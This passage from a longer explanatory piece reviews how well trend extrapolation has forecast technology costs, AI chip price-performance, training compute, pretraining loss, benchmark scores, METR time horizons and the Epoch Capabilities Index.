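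| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Typical error in level after five years | Typical timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1.9x | 1.3 years |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 2.7x | 2.2 years |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 2.3x | 1.5 years |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 9.0x | 2.6 years |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5x | 4.0 years |

Technologies that improve faster also improve less predictably. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, and this formula accounted for 87% of its variation. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

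The pattern looks different when errors are measured in years. A fast technology has larger shocks, but it also makes up a given shortfall sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel. Solar panels have the smallest error in level in the table but the largest timing error. A technology that improved as fast as transistors and had the volatility expected from the line would have a timing error of about 2.1 years. The error for DRAM is close to that, but the error for transistors is much smaller, which means Moore's law was an unusually steady trend.

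For forecasts of up to 20 years, the actual errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because the shocks were not independent. A year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next. This raises the typical five-year error for transistors from a factor of 1.9 to about 2.3, or from 1.3 years of progress to about 1.7.

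The 63% value was chosen because it matched the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only 27%, excluding the most extreme ones. Still, the single value of 63% fit the errors well at nearly all of the 20 horizons, and it also fit their overall spread.

The choice of technologies is a more serious limitation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting from the middle of the period could not have known which technologies would be dropped. The test therefore measures the errors of a forecaster who already knows that a technology will keep improving and only has to predict how fast. Even with that advantage, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly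 too optimistic.

Most of the 53 technologies are also industrial chemicals, and the transistor series ends in the mid-2000s, before chip costs began to fall more slowly. Still, improvement rates within the data seem to have been fairly stable. Forecasts became more accurate as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 years tested in detail. If the rates had been changing quickly, older data would have made the forecasts worse.

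### Moore's law and Wright's law

A forecast based only on time assumes that progress happens whatever people do. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed instead that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. This rule, known as *Wright's law*, is often explained by learning, since a manufacturer that has built more aircraft has had more chances to find cheaper methods.

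*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) also used backtests, comparing six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law, in its general form of a steady percentage fall in cost each year, close behind. A rule based on economies of scale, which uses each year's output instead of the running total, did worse over short periods. A rule that combined time and total output fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues excluded it from the final comparison.

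Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one forecasting rule to another. They also found exponential improvement outside computing, including in beer production, which improves much more slowly.

Moore's law and Wright's law perform so similarly because the total output of most technologies grows exponentially. Suppose the total number of transistors ever made doubles every year while the cost of each falls by 39%. A forecaster can attribute the 39% to the passing of a year, as Moore's law does, or to the doubling of output, as Wright's law does, and the forecasts will be the same. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

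The laws give different forecasts when output stops following its trend. If the total in this example started doubling every two years instead of every year, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall by only 22% a year. After ten years, its forecast would be about 12 times higher than that of Moore's law. The historical data contain few tests like this because annual production rarely fell by much in any of the 62 technologies. Because people buy more chips when they get cheaper, the data also can't show whether growth in production caused costs to fall or resulted from it.

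### Why chips kept improving

Moore's law came mainly from engineers repeatedly shrinking transistors. Halving a transistor's width and length lets four times as many fit on the same area of silicon. Each transistor then becomes cheaper, as long as processing a wafer costs less than four times as much as before.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers reduced a transistor's voltage along with its size, it would switch faster, and a given area of chip would use no more power. For about three decades this relationship, known as *Dennard scaling*, let chipmakers add more transistors and make each one faster without overheating the chip. Few technologies have had such a convenient way to improve, which may help explain why transistor costs were less volatile than one would expect from how fast they fell.

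The chip industry also planned around Moore's law. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps that gave target dates and transistor sizes for future chips and listed the problems they had to solve. A company making lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, could then spend years developing one for a certain transistor size, with some confidence that its customers would be ready to use it. Moore's law was partly a schedule that the industry was trying to meet, which should have made it more accurate as a forecast. The success of Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence about technologies without such coordination.

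Keeping the rate steady also took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. If the industry had kept research at its 1971 level, progress would presumably have slowed long ago. A growing market for chips paid for the extra researchers. Sales and research both grew over time, which is another reason it is so difficult to separate the effect of time from the effect of output.

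### Where the trends broke

Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, shows how badly a long and regular trend can fail. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, so clock speed doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, processors would have exceeded 600 gigahertz by 2024. The fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz, so the forecast would have been about 100 times too high.

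Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s because Dennard scaling ended. Engineers could still make transistors smaller, but they could no longer reduce the voltage in step, because too much current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. Higher speeds would have produced more heat than a cooling system could remove, so manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. The trends in clock speed and transistors per chip had looked about equally reliable until then, but a forecaster who extended the clock speed trend would have been wrong almost immediately, while forecasts of transistors per chip would have remained roughly right.

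The original form of Moore's law slowed later and more gradually. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company was taking closer to two and a half years than two to move to each new generation. The fall in cost per transistor slowed more. New generations needed more processing steps and far more expensive machines, so the price of a wafer rose almost as fast as the number of transistors on it. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling with a generation introduced more than ten years earlier. A forecast that applied the transistor drift of −0.50 to the years since 2012 would therefore have been too optimistic by far more than the typical errors above.

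Computing became cheaper anyway, because designers could get more calculation out of each transistor. Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, turned out to suit neural networks. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated for Epoch AI that the calculations per second a dollar buys on these chips had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. That is an improvement of about 33% a year, much slower than the improvement in transistor costs in earlier decades. A broad measure such as price-performance is easier to forecast than clock speed, partly because engineers have several ways to improve it and can switch when one stops working.

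### AI chips since 2023

Price-performance has improved faster during the AI boom. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), after inflation, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch measures performance by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter, less precise numbers doesn't count as an improvement by itself.

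Three years is a short period, but the rate of improvement was the same over nine. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year.

Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecast that extended the slow trend from mid-2024 would have predicted less than half of the actual level by the end of 2025. Extending the fast trend beyond 2025 assumes that the next generation will arrive just as quickly and be just as large an improvement. The series is too short to estimate volatility with Farmer and Lafond's formula, which needs at least four yearly changes. It contains only two complete ones, a gain of 23% followed by one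 of 91%.

Profit margins also affect these figures. Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, while Google designs its own chips and has mostly paid only its manufacturing partners for them. At late-2025 prices, Google's TPU v6e provided 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that difference is Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, measured price-performance would jump even if the chips stayed the same.

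The total computing power that companies buy has grown much faster than price-performance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

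According to Epoch, quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $22 billion a year later, almost exactly as fast as the capacity sold. Price-performance hardly changed, so nearly all of the sixfold growth in capacity came from higher spending. By the end of 2025, quarterly spending had reached $60 billion and the chips were about two and a half times as cost-effective as in early 2024, so spending and better chips contributed about equally to growth in those two years.

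This sequence doesn't fit the simplest version of Wright's law. Output grew fastest in 2023, when price-performance was almost flat, and price-performance improved fastest after the growth in output had slowed. But it takes several years to design a chip and prepare to manufacture it, so Blackwell could not have been a response to orders placed in 2023. If Wright's law holds for AI chips, the extra production and research of the boom should lead to faster improvement later in the decade. That would be a better test of the law than most historical tests, because output has risen so far above its earlier trend.

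The growth rate also depends on what is counted. The 2.5-fold figure is for new chips, while Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. The largest single data centres have grown about as fast as the total stock, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Construction plans can show early whether such a trend is likely to continue, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known site in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about six million by then, so the trend will slow unless another company builds a site much larger than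 Hyperion.

### Peak speed and useful work

Capacity figures like these describe what chips could do under ideal conditions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification.

The difference matters most for *inference*, which means running a finished model. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch the model's stored values and a record of the text so far from memory. The chips often finish the arithmetic long before the next numbers arrive, so their calculating parts sit idle. Companies reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, but the record of each user's text takes up memory. Large models are also spread over many chips, which have to exchange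 results constantly. A chip with faster memory and better connections can therefore serve more users even if its peak speed is no higher.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using this index and chip sales data, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in one year, doubling every five and a half months. Its capacity in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold, doubling about every nine months. A forecaster who had perfectly predicted the growth in 8-bit operations would still have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents by almost half.

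One year of data can't show whether the gap will persist, and chip designers may have already found the easiest improvements in memory and connections. The result also depends on the kind of work. Agents use long texts, which put a heavy load on memory, so the index might show a smaller gain for short questions. Raw operations remain a better guide for training, where chips process huge batches of text at once and spend more of their time calculating.

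More capacity also doesn't guarantee lower prices for users. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compared supply and demand as if every AI chip in the world were running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. Demand seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch thought a shortage was likely soon, especially for agents. In a shortage, companies can charge more for access to the best models even while chips get cheaper per operation. Hardware price-performance therefore poorly predicts what AI will cost to use in the short run.

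### Training compute and budgets

The compute used in the largest training runs has been much harder to predict than the price of a chip. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, which reported that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It had increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

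The trend did not last. AlphaGo Zero took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and GPT-3, almost three years later, took about the same. Growth then resumed at a slower pace. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, estimates growth of 4.3-fold a year for all notable models since 2010. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

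If the 3.4-month doubling had continued from AlphaGo Zero, record training compute would have reached GPT-6 Astra's level in spring 2021, more than five years before it did. By September 2026, the forecast would have been more than 100,000 times too high. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest, so a larger training run may be missing from the record. But even if the true record were ten times higher, that would account for less than a year of the timing error.

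A simple calculation in 2018 would have been enough to predict that the trend would end soon. If chips were becoming 40% more cost-effective each year, a developer would have to spend about eight times as much each year, or train for longer, to increase compute 11.5-fold annually. At that rate of spending growth, the cost of a run would rise from $1 million to $1 trillion within seven years. Amodei and Hernandez acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, though they thought it could continue for some time. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (AI Impacts, 2018), Ryan Carey calculated that it could last at most another three and a half to ten years, depending on how much someone was willing to spend, but it ended in less than three and a half.

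The slower trend since 2020 also depends on higher spending. Epoch estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year. If training compute has risen fivefold a year, the amount each dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the separate estimate for AI chips. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest.

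Past averages predict next year's chip price-performance better than next year's training budgets. Price-performance depends on the work of many engineers at many companies, so it can't change very much in a single year. A few companies and their investors determine training budgets, which can multiply after a success such as ChatGPT, as they did in 2023, or stall if investors lose confidence.

Budgets also have a limit. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If spending kept quadrupling each year, it would exceed the output of the US economy, roughly $30 trillion, in less than five years. The trend must slow before then, but a forecaster can't tell from past spending whether that will happen in 2027 or 2030.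 The timing matters because three more years of fourfold growth would raise the company's spending 64-fold, while three years of better chips at the current rate would raise the computing power of a fixed budget only 3.3-fold.

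## How well AI capability trends have predicted themselves

AI ability has no natural unit comparable to a chip's transistor count or operations per second. Forecasters instead extend trends in how well a model predicts text, how it scores on a benchmark, how long a task it can complete, or where it ranks on an index that combines many benchmarks. These measures have often shown progress speeding up at different times.

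### Training loss

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that is given the words "I really like" and assigns some probability to the word that came next, "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over every token in a text. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity.

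In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws in which loss falls smoothly as a model's size, training text and compute increase. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses the scaling law given earlier, which comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. With their constants, ten times the compute would lower the loss of their main model, Chinchilla, by about 0.07. The next tenfold increase would lower it by 0.05, and the one after that by 0.04. Loss should therefore fall more and more slowly if compute grows exponentially at a steady rate.

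Scaling laws work well when the model design, mix of data and training method stay fixed. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code by fitting a curve to smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

But recipes change, and a scaling law can't predict how. Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team found that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size, and Chinchilla beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), mentioned earlier, reports how much recipes improved from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han varied the training data, so they couldn't fairly compare models by their loss on a fixed text and used ten relatively easy benchmarks instead.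 For training runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, which a scaling law fitted to the 2019 recipe would have missed.

### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

AI companies rarely publish their models' pretraining losses, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The losses were measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) then analysed 13 of the models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast, whereas standard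 scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The typical probability that OpenAI's best predictor gave to the right token therefore grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

Extending the old line from November 2024 would have predicted a fall of about 0.04 over the next two years. The fitted lines show a fall of about 0.14, which the old pace would not have produced until 2031, so the forecast would have been too late by more than four years. No outsider could have made this forecast, because the figures were secret. Even OpenAI had only a few models to fit a line to.

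gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If this fully explains the break, the average rate over the full period is a better guide to the future than the rate before or after the break. That average is a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. In that case, the fall should also slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

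The results for individual models give this explanation some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. A company can therefore get a much lower loss in any given year by training a bigger model. In April 2026, two months after METR's breakpoint, an analyst with all of OpenAI's data would have seen that the newest model, GPT-5.5, predicted code no better than GPT-4.5. The break became hard to dismiss as noise only after later models were released.

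Measurement problems could also have distorted the record. OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a sudden improvement in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data might explain it, since the test consists of code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits the test set is small.

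Even a correct forecast of loss would have been a poor forecast of what AI could do. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before the company uses reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining but does not depend on this second stage. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. The industry's best models took about two years to gain 22 points, as described below.

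### Benchmark scores and the S-shaped curve

A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve as models improve. It rises slowly while almost every question is too hard, quickly when many questions are within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. Epoch AI describes the curve with this equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this curve, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. Going from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, as does going from 40% to 60%. The three rises therefore represent similar amounts of progress, although the last is ten times as large as the first in percentage points.

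A benchmark's slope determines how quickly it *saturates*, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. If the best models gain 14 points a year, as they have recently, that takes less than a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Across all benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that saturation usually takes one to three years.

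These curves can make steady progress look like a sudden jump followed by a stall. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and ability grows by 14 points a year. The score will be 28% after one year, 88% after two and 99% after three. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give 54% for the second year, which is 34 percentage points too low. Extending the second year's gain would give 148% for the third. A change of slope on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has changed pace, unless the analyst already knows how steep the curve is.

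Faults in a benchmark can lower the highest score a model can reach. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, so Epoch rescales the old scores as if 57% were the maximum. On that scale, the record of 40.7% at the end of 2025 counts as about 71%. Part of the apparent leap to 94% in 2026 probably came from correcting the test. Forecasters who undershot it, including Todd, may therefore have underestimated AI progress by less than it appears from the raw scores.

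A forecaster looking two years ahead also often has no trend to extend. In November 2024 FrontierMath was new and the best score was 2%, which was compatible with almost any rate of progress. By the time a benchmark has enough scores to show a trend, it may be only a year away from saturation. Even an accurate forecast of a score may be a poor guide to usefulness. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

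### Predicting scores from compute

Analysts can also try to predict scores from training compute instead of the date. David Owen tested this for Epoch AI in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using 11 model families spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen fitted S-shaped curves to the smaller models' scores and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The typical error was six percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because some tasks improve sooner than expected and others later, so the errors partly cancel.

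Later studies give reasons for caution about predicting scores on individual tasks. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) examined published attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss and found that a simple scaling law fitted well in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explained why scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict. Scaling laws predict how much probability a model gives to the right answer, but its score also depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong ones, so the right answer can become more probable while a wrong one remains the most probable.

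OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 fits these results. OpenAI predicted how well the model would do on a set of programming problems from the results of models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on another task, which tests whether a model judges a decision by what was known when someone made it, scores had fallen steadily as models got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The models in Owen's tests also differed mainly in pretraining. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows what happens when companies start spending heavily on reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. A curve fitted to pretraining compute can't account for either change.

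### Sudden abilities

If abilities can appear without warning, extending a trend will sometimes fail, however good the data are. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which larger models have but small ones lack, and which no one could have predicted from the small models' scores. For example, small versions of GPT-3 failed almost completely at multi-digit arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

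Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness mostly came from the scoring. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities on the benchmark they examined appeared under two measures that give no credit for a near miss. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When the researchers gave partial credit, the apparent jumps became smooth curves.

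That is a good argument against the idea that something abrupt happens inside the model. It helps forecasters less, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and users notice when a model goes from useless to useful. A smoother measure can give warning, but only if someone has chosen the right one beforehand. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found tasks on which scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below some threshold, even with measures that gave partial credit. So the loss at which an ability appears has to be discovered by experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complained about OpenAI's loss record that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

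### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids some of the problems of percentages because it is measured in human working time, which has no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging in length from a few seconds to many hours. METR paid people extra for success or speed, and counted them as failing if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. It set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow people affect less than they would an ordinary average. Leaving out the people who failed probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

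METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, relating its success rate to the logarithm of task length. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve gives 80% at one hour and 20% at 16 hours, the horizon is four hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in February 2025 was about 50 minutes. This 1,500-fold increase amounts to 10.6 doublings in six years, or one every seven months.

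The exponential trend depends partly on how METR chose its tasks. Their lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly constant rate. Equal gains in score therefore multiply the horizon by similar factors. The trend could slow if week-long tasks turn out to be harder, relative to their length, than hour-long ones.

Kwa and colleagues noticed in March 2025 that the models released since 2024 fitted a doubling time closer to four months. METR revised its method in January 2026, expanding its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take more than eight hours, up from 14. The revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from about 5.5 months to 4.3. By November 2026 the estimate was 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

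At the start of 2024, the best horizon was between five and ten minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives a forecast of one to two hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, so the forecast would have been six to 12 times too low, and the trend would have reached 12 hours between a year and a half and a little over two years late. Even the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the forecast. This is a backtest, because METR did not publish the measure until 2025 and nobody could have made the forecast at the time.

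The new pace would have been very hard to distinguish from noise in its first year. A horizon that doubles every four months gains 1.3 more doublings in a year than one that doubles every seven, but the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is 3.6 doublings wide. Comparisons between successive models are even less reliable. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks before Opus 4.6. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that the horizon was doubling every eight weeks. The evidence for a faster trend comes from many models over about two years, because no single model could establish it.

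The intervals are widest for the best models because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its fitted success rate falls to 50% only at lengths beyond those tested, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few failures. This is why METR warns about horizons above 16 hours. New tasks of that length are expensive because people have to complete them too, and any change to the task set makes new figures harder to compare with old ones.

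### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many of them. If some models have scores on both an easy benchmark and a medium one, and others have scores on both the medium benchmark and a hard one, the overlaps show how far apart the three are in difficulty. Epoch applies the equation given above to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. It uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release dates. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

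In November 2026 Epoch switched from calculating a single best-fitting value for each model to a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It also allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

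The new method can't process a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters such scores as 99.9%. On an S-shaped curve, the distance from 99.9% to 99.99% is as great as the distance from 50% to 91%, so this arbitrary choice of cut-off could matter, and Tim H (2026) argues that it does in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

Progress on the index accelerated when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the record score rose by six points a year before then and has risen by 14 points a year since. The table compares the record with two simple forecasts calculated from Epoch's figures. The first extends the old trend. The second assumes that reasoning gave AI a single boost, which ended with o1, and that progress then returned to its old rate.

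| Date | Best model | Score | Old trend | One boost, then the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 133 | n/a |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 | 134 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 138 | 147 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 141 | 149 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 146 | 155 |

A forecast that extended the old trend for two years would have been 28 points too low, which is more than four years of progress at the old rate. Even this understates the error a forecaster would have made at the time, because Epoch's old trend includes models released up to February 2025. A line through only the five record-setting models available in early September 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches just 134 by November 2026.

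The boost showed up quickly. When o1-mini came out, it was still within the old trend's 90% range, which went up to about 138. Three months later, o1 was clearly outside it. But it took about another year to establish that the slope had changed as well. In August 2025, GPT-5 was only three points above the path for a single boost, and the ranges for individual models were often two points or more in each direction. By December the gap was six points. A forecaster in early 2025 had less evidence than the table suggests, because these are today's scores, calculated with some benchmarks that did not exist at the time, and Epoch had not yet created the index when o1 was released.

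### Testing for an acceleration

A line with a bend in it will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, so a good fit is not enough to show that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead tested how well curves predicted later models. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and two indexes built from mathematics problems and WeirdML, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, scored their predictions, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the next six months.

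Alternatives to the straight line did better on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. In that fit, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't show whether progress moved to a new constant rate or is still accelerating. Those two possibilities would give very different forecasts by 2028.

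WeirdML was the exception, as a straight line fitted its scores best. It allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. They also aren't independent, because the ECI's 59 benchmarks include both METR's time horizon and FrontierMath, and FrontierMath also contributes to the mathematics index.

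The industry-wide record can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger Nostalgebraist recently split the ECI by developer. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the industry's record did not speed up twice. METR largely attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with research, but Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the gain from reasoning models a year late.

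Anthropic's own version of the index can be interpreted in more than one way. METR rejected the idea that the company's Mythos models had brought only a single jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one than a single steep line implies. The graph has too few models to choose between these two fits with much confidence.

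Claude Fable 5.2 has raised the same question about the industry's record score. Epoch's trend for reasoning models, based on data from the start of September 2026, forecast a record of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The model scored 174, at the top of that range. Even if the trend hasn't changed, one record in 20 should land above such a range, and Epoch calls the score "just one data point".

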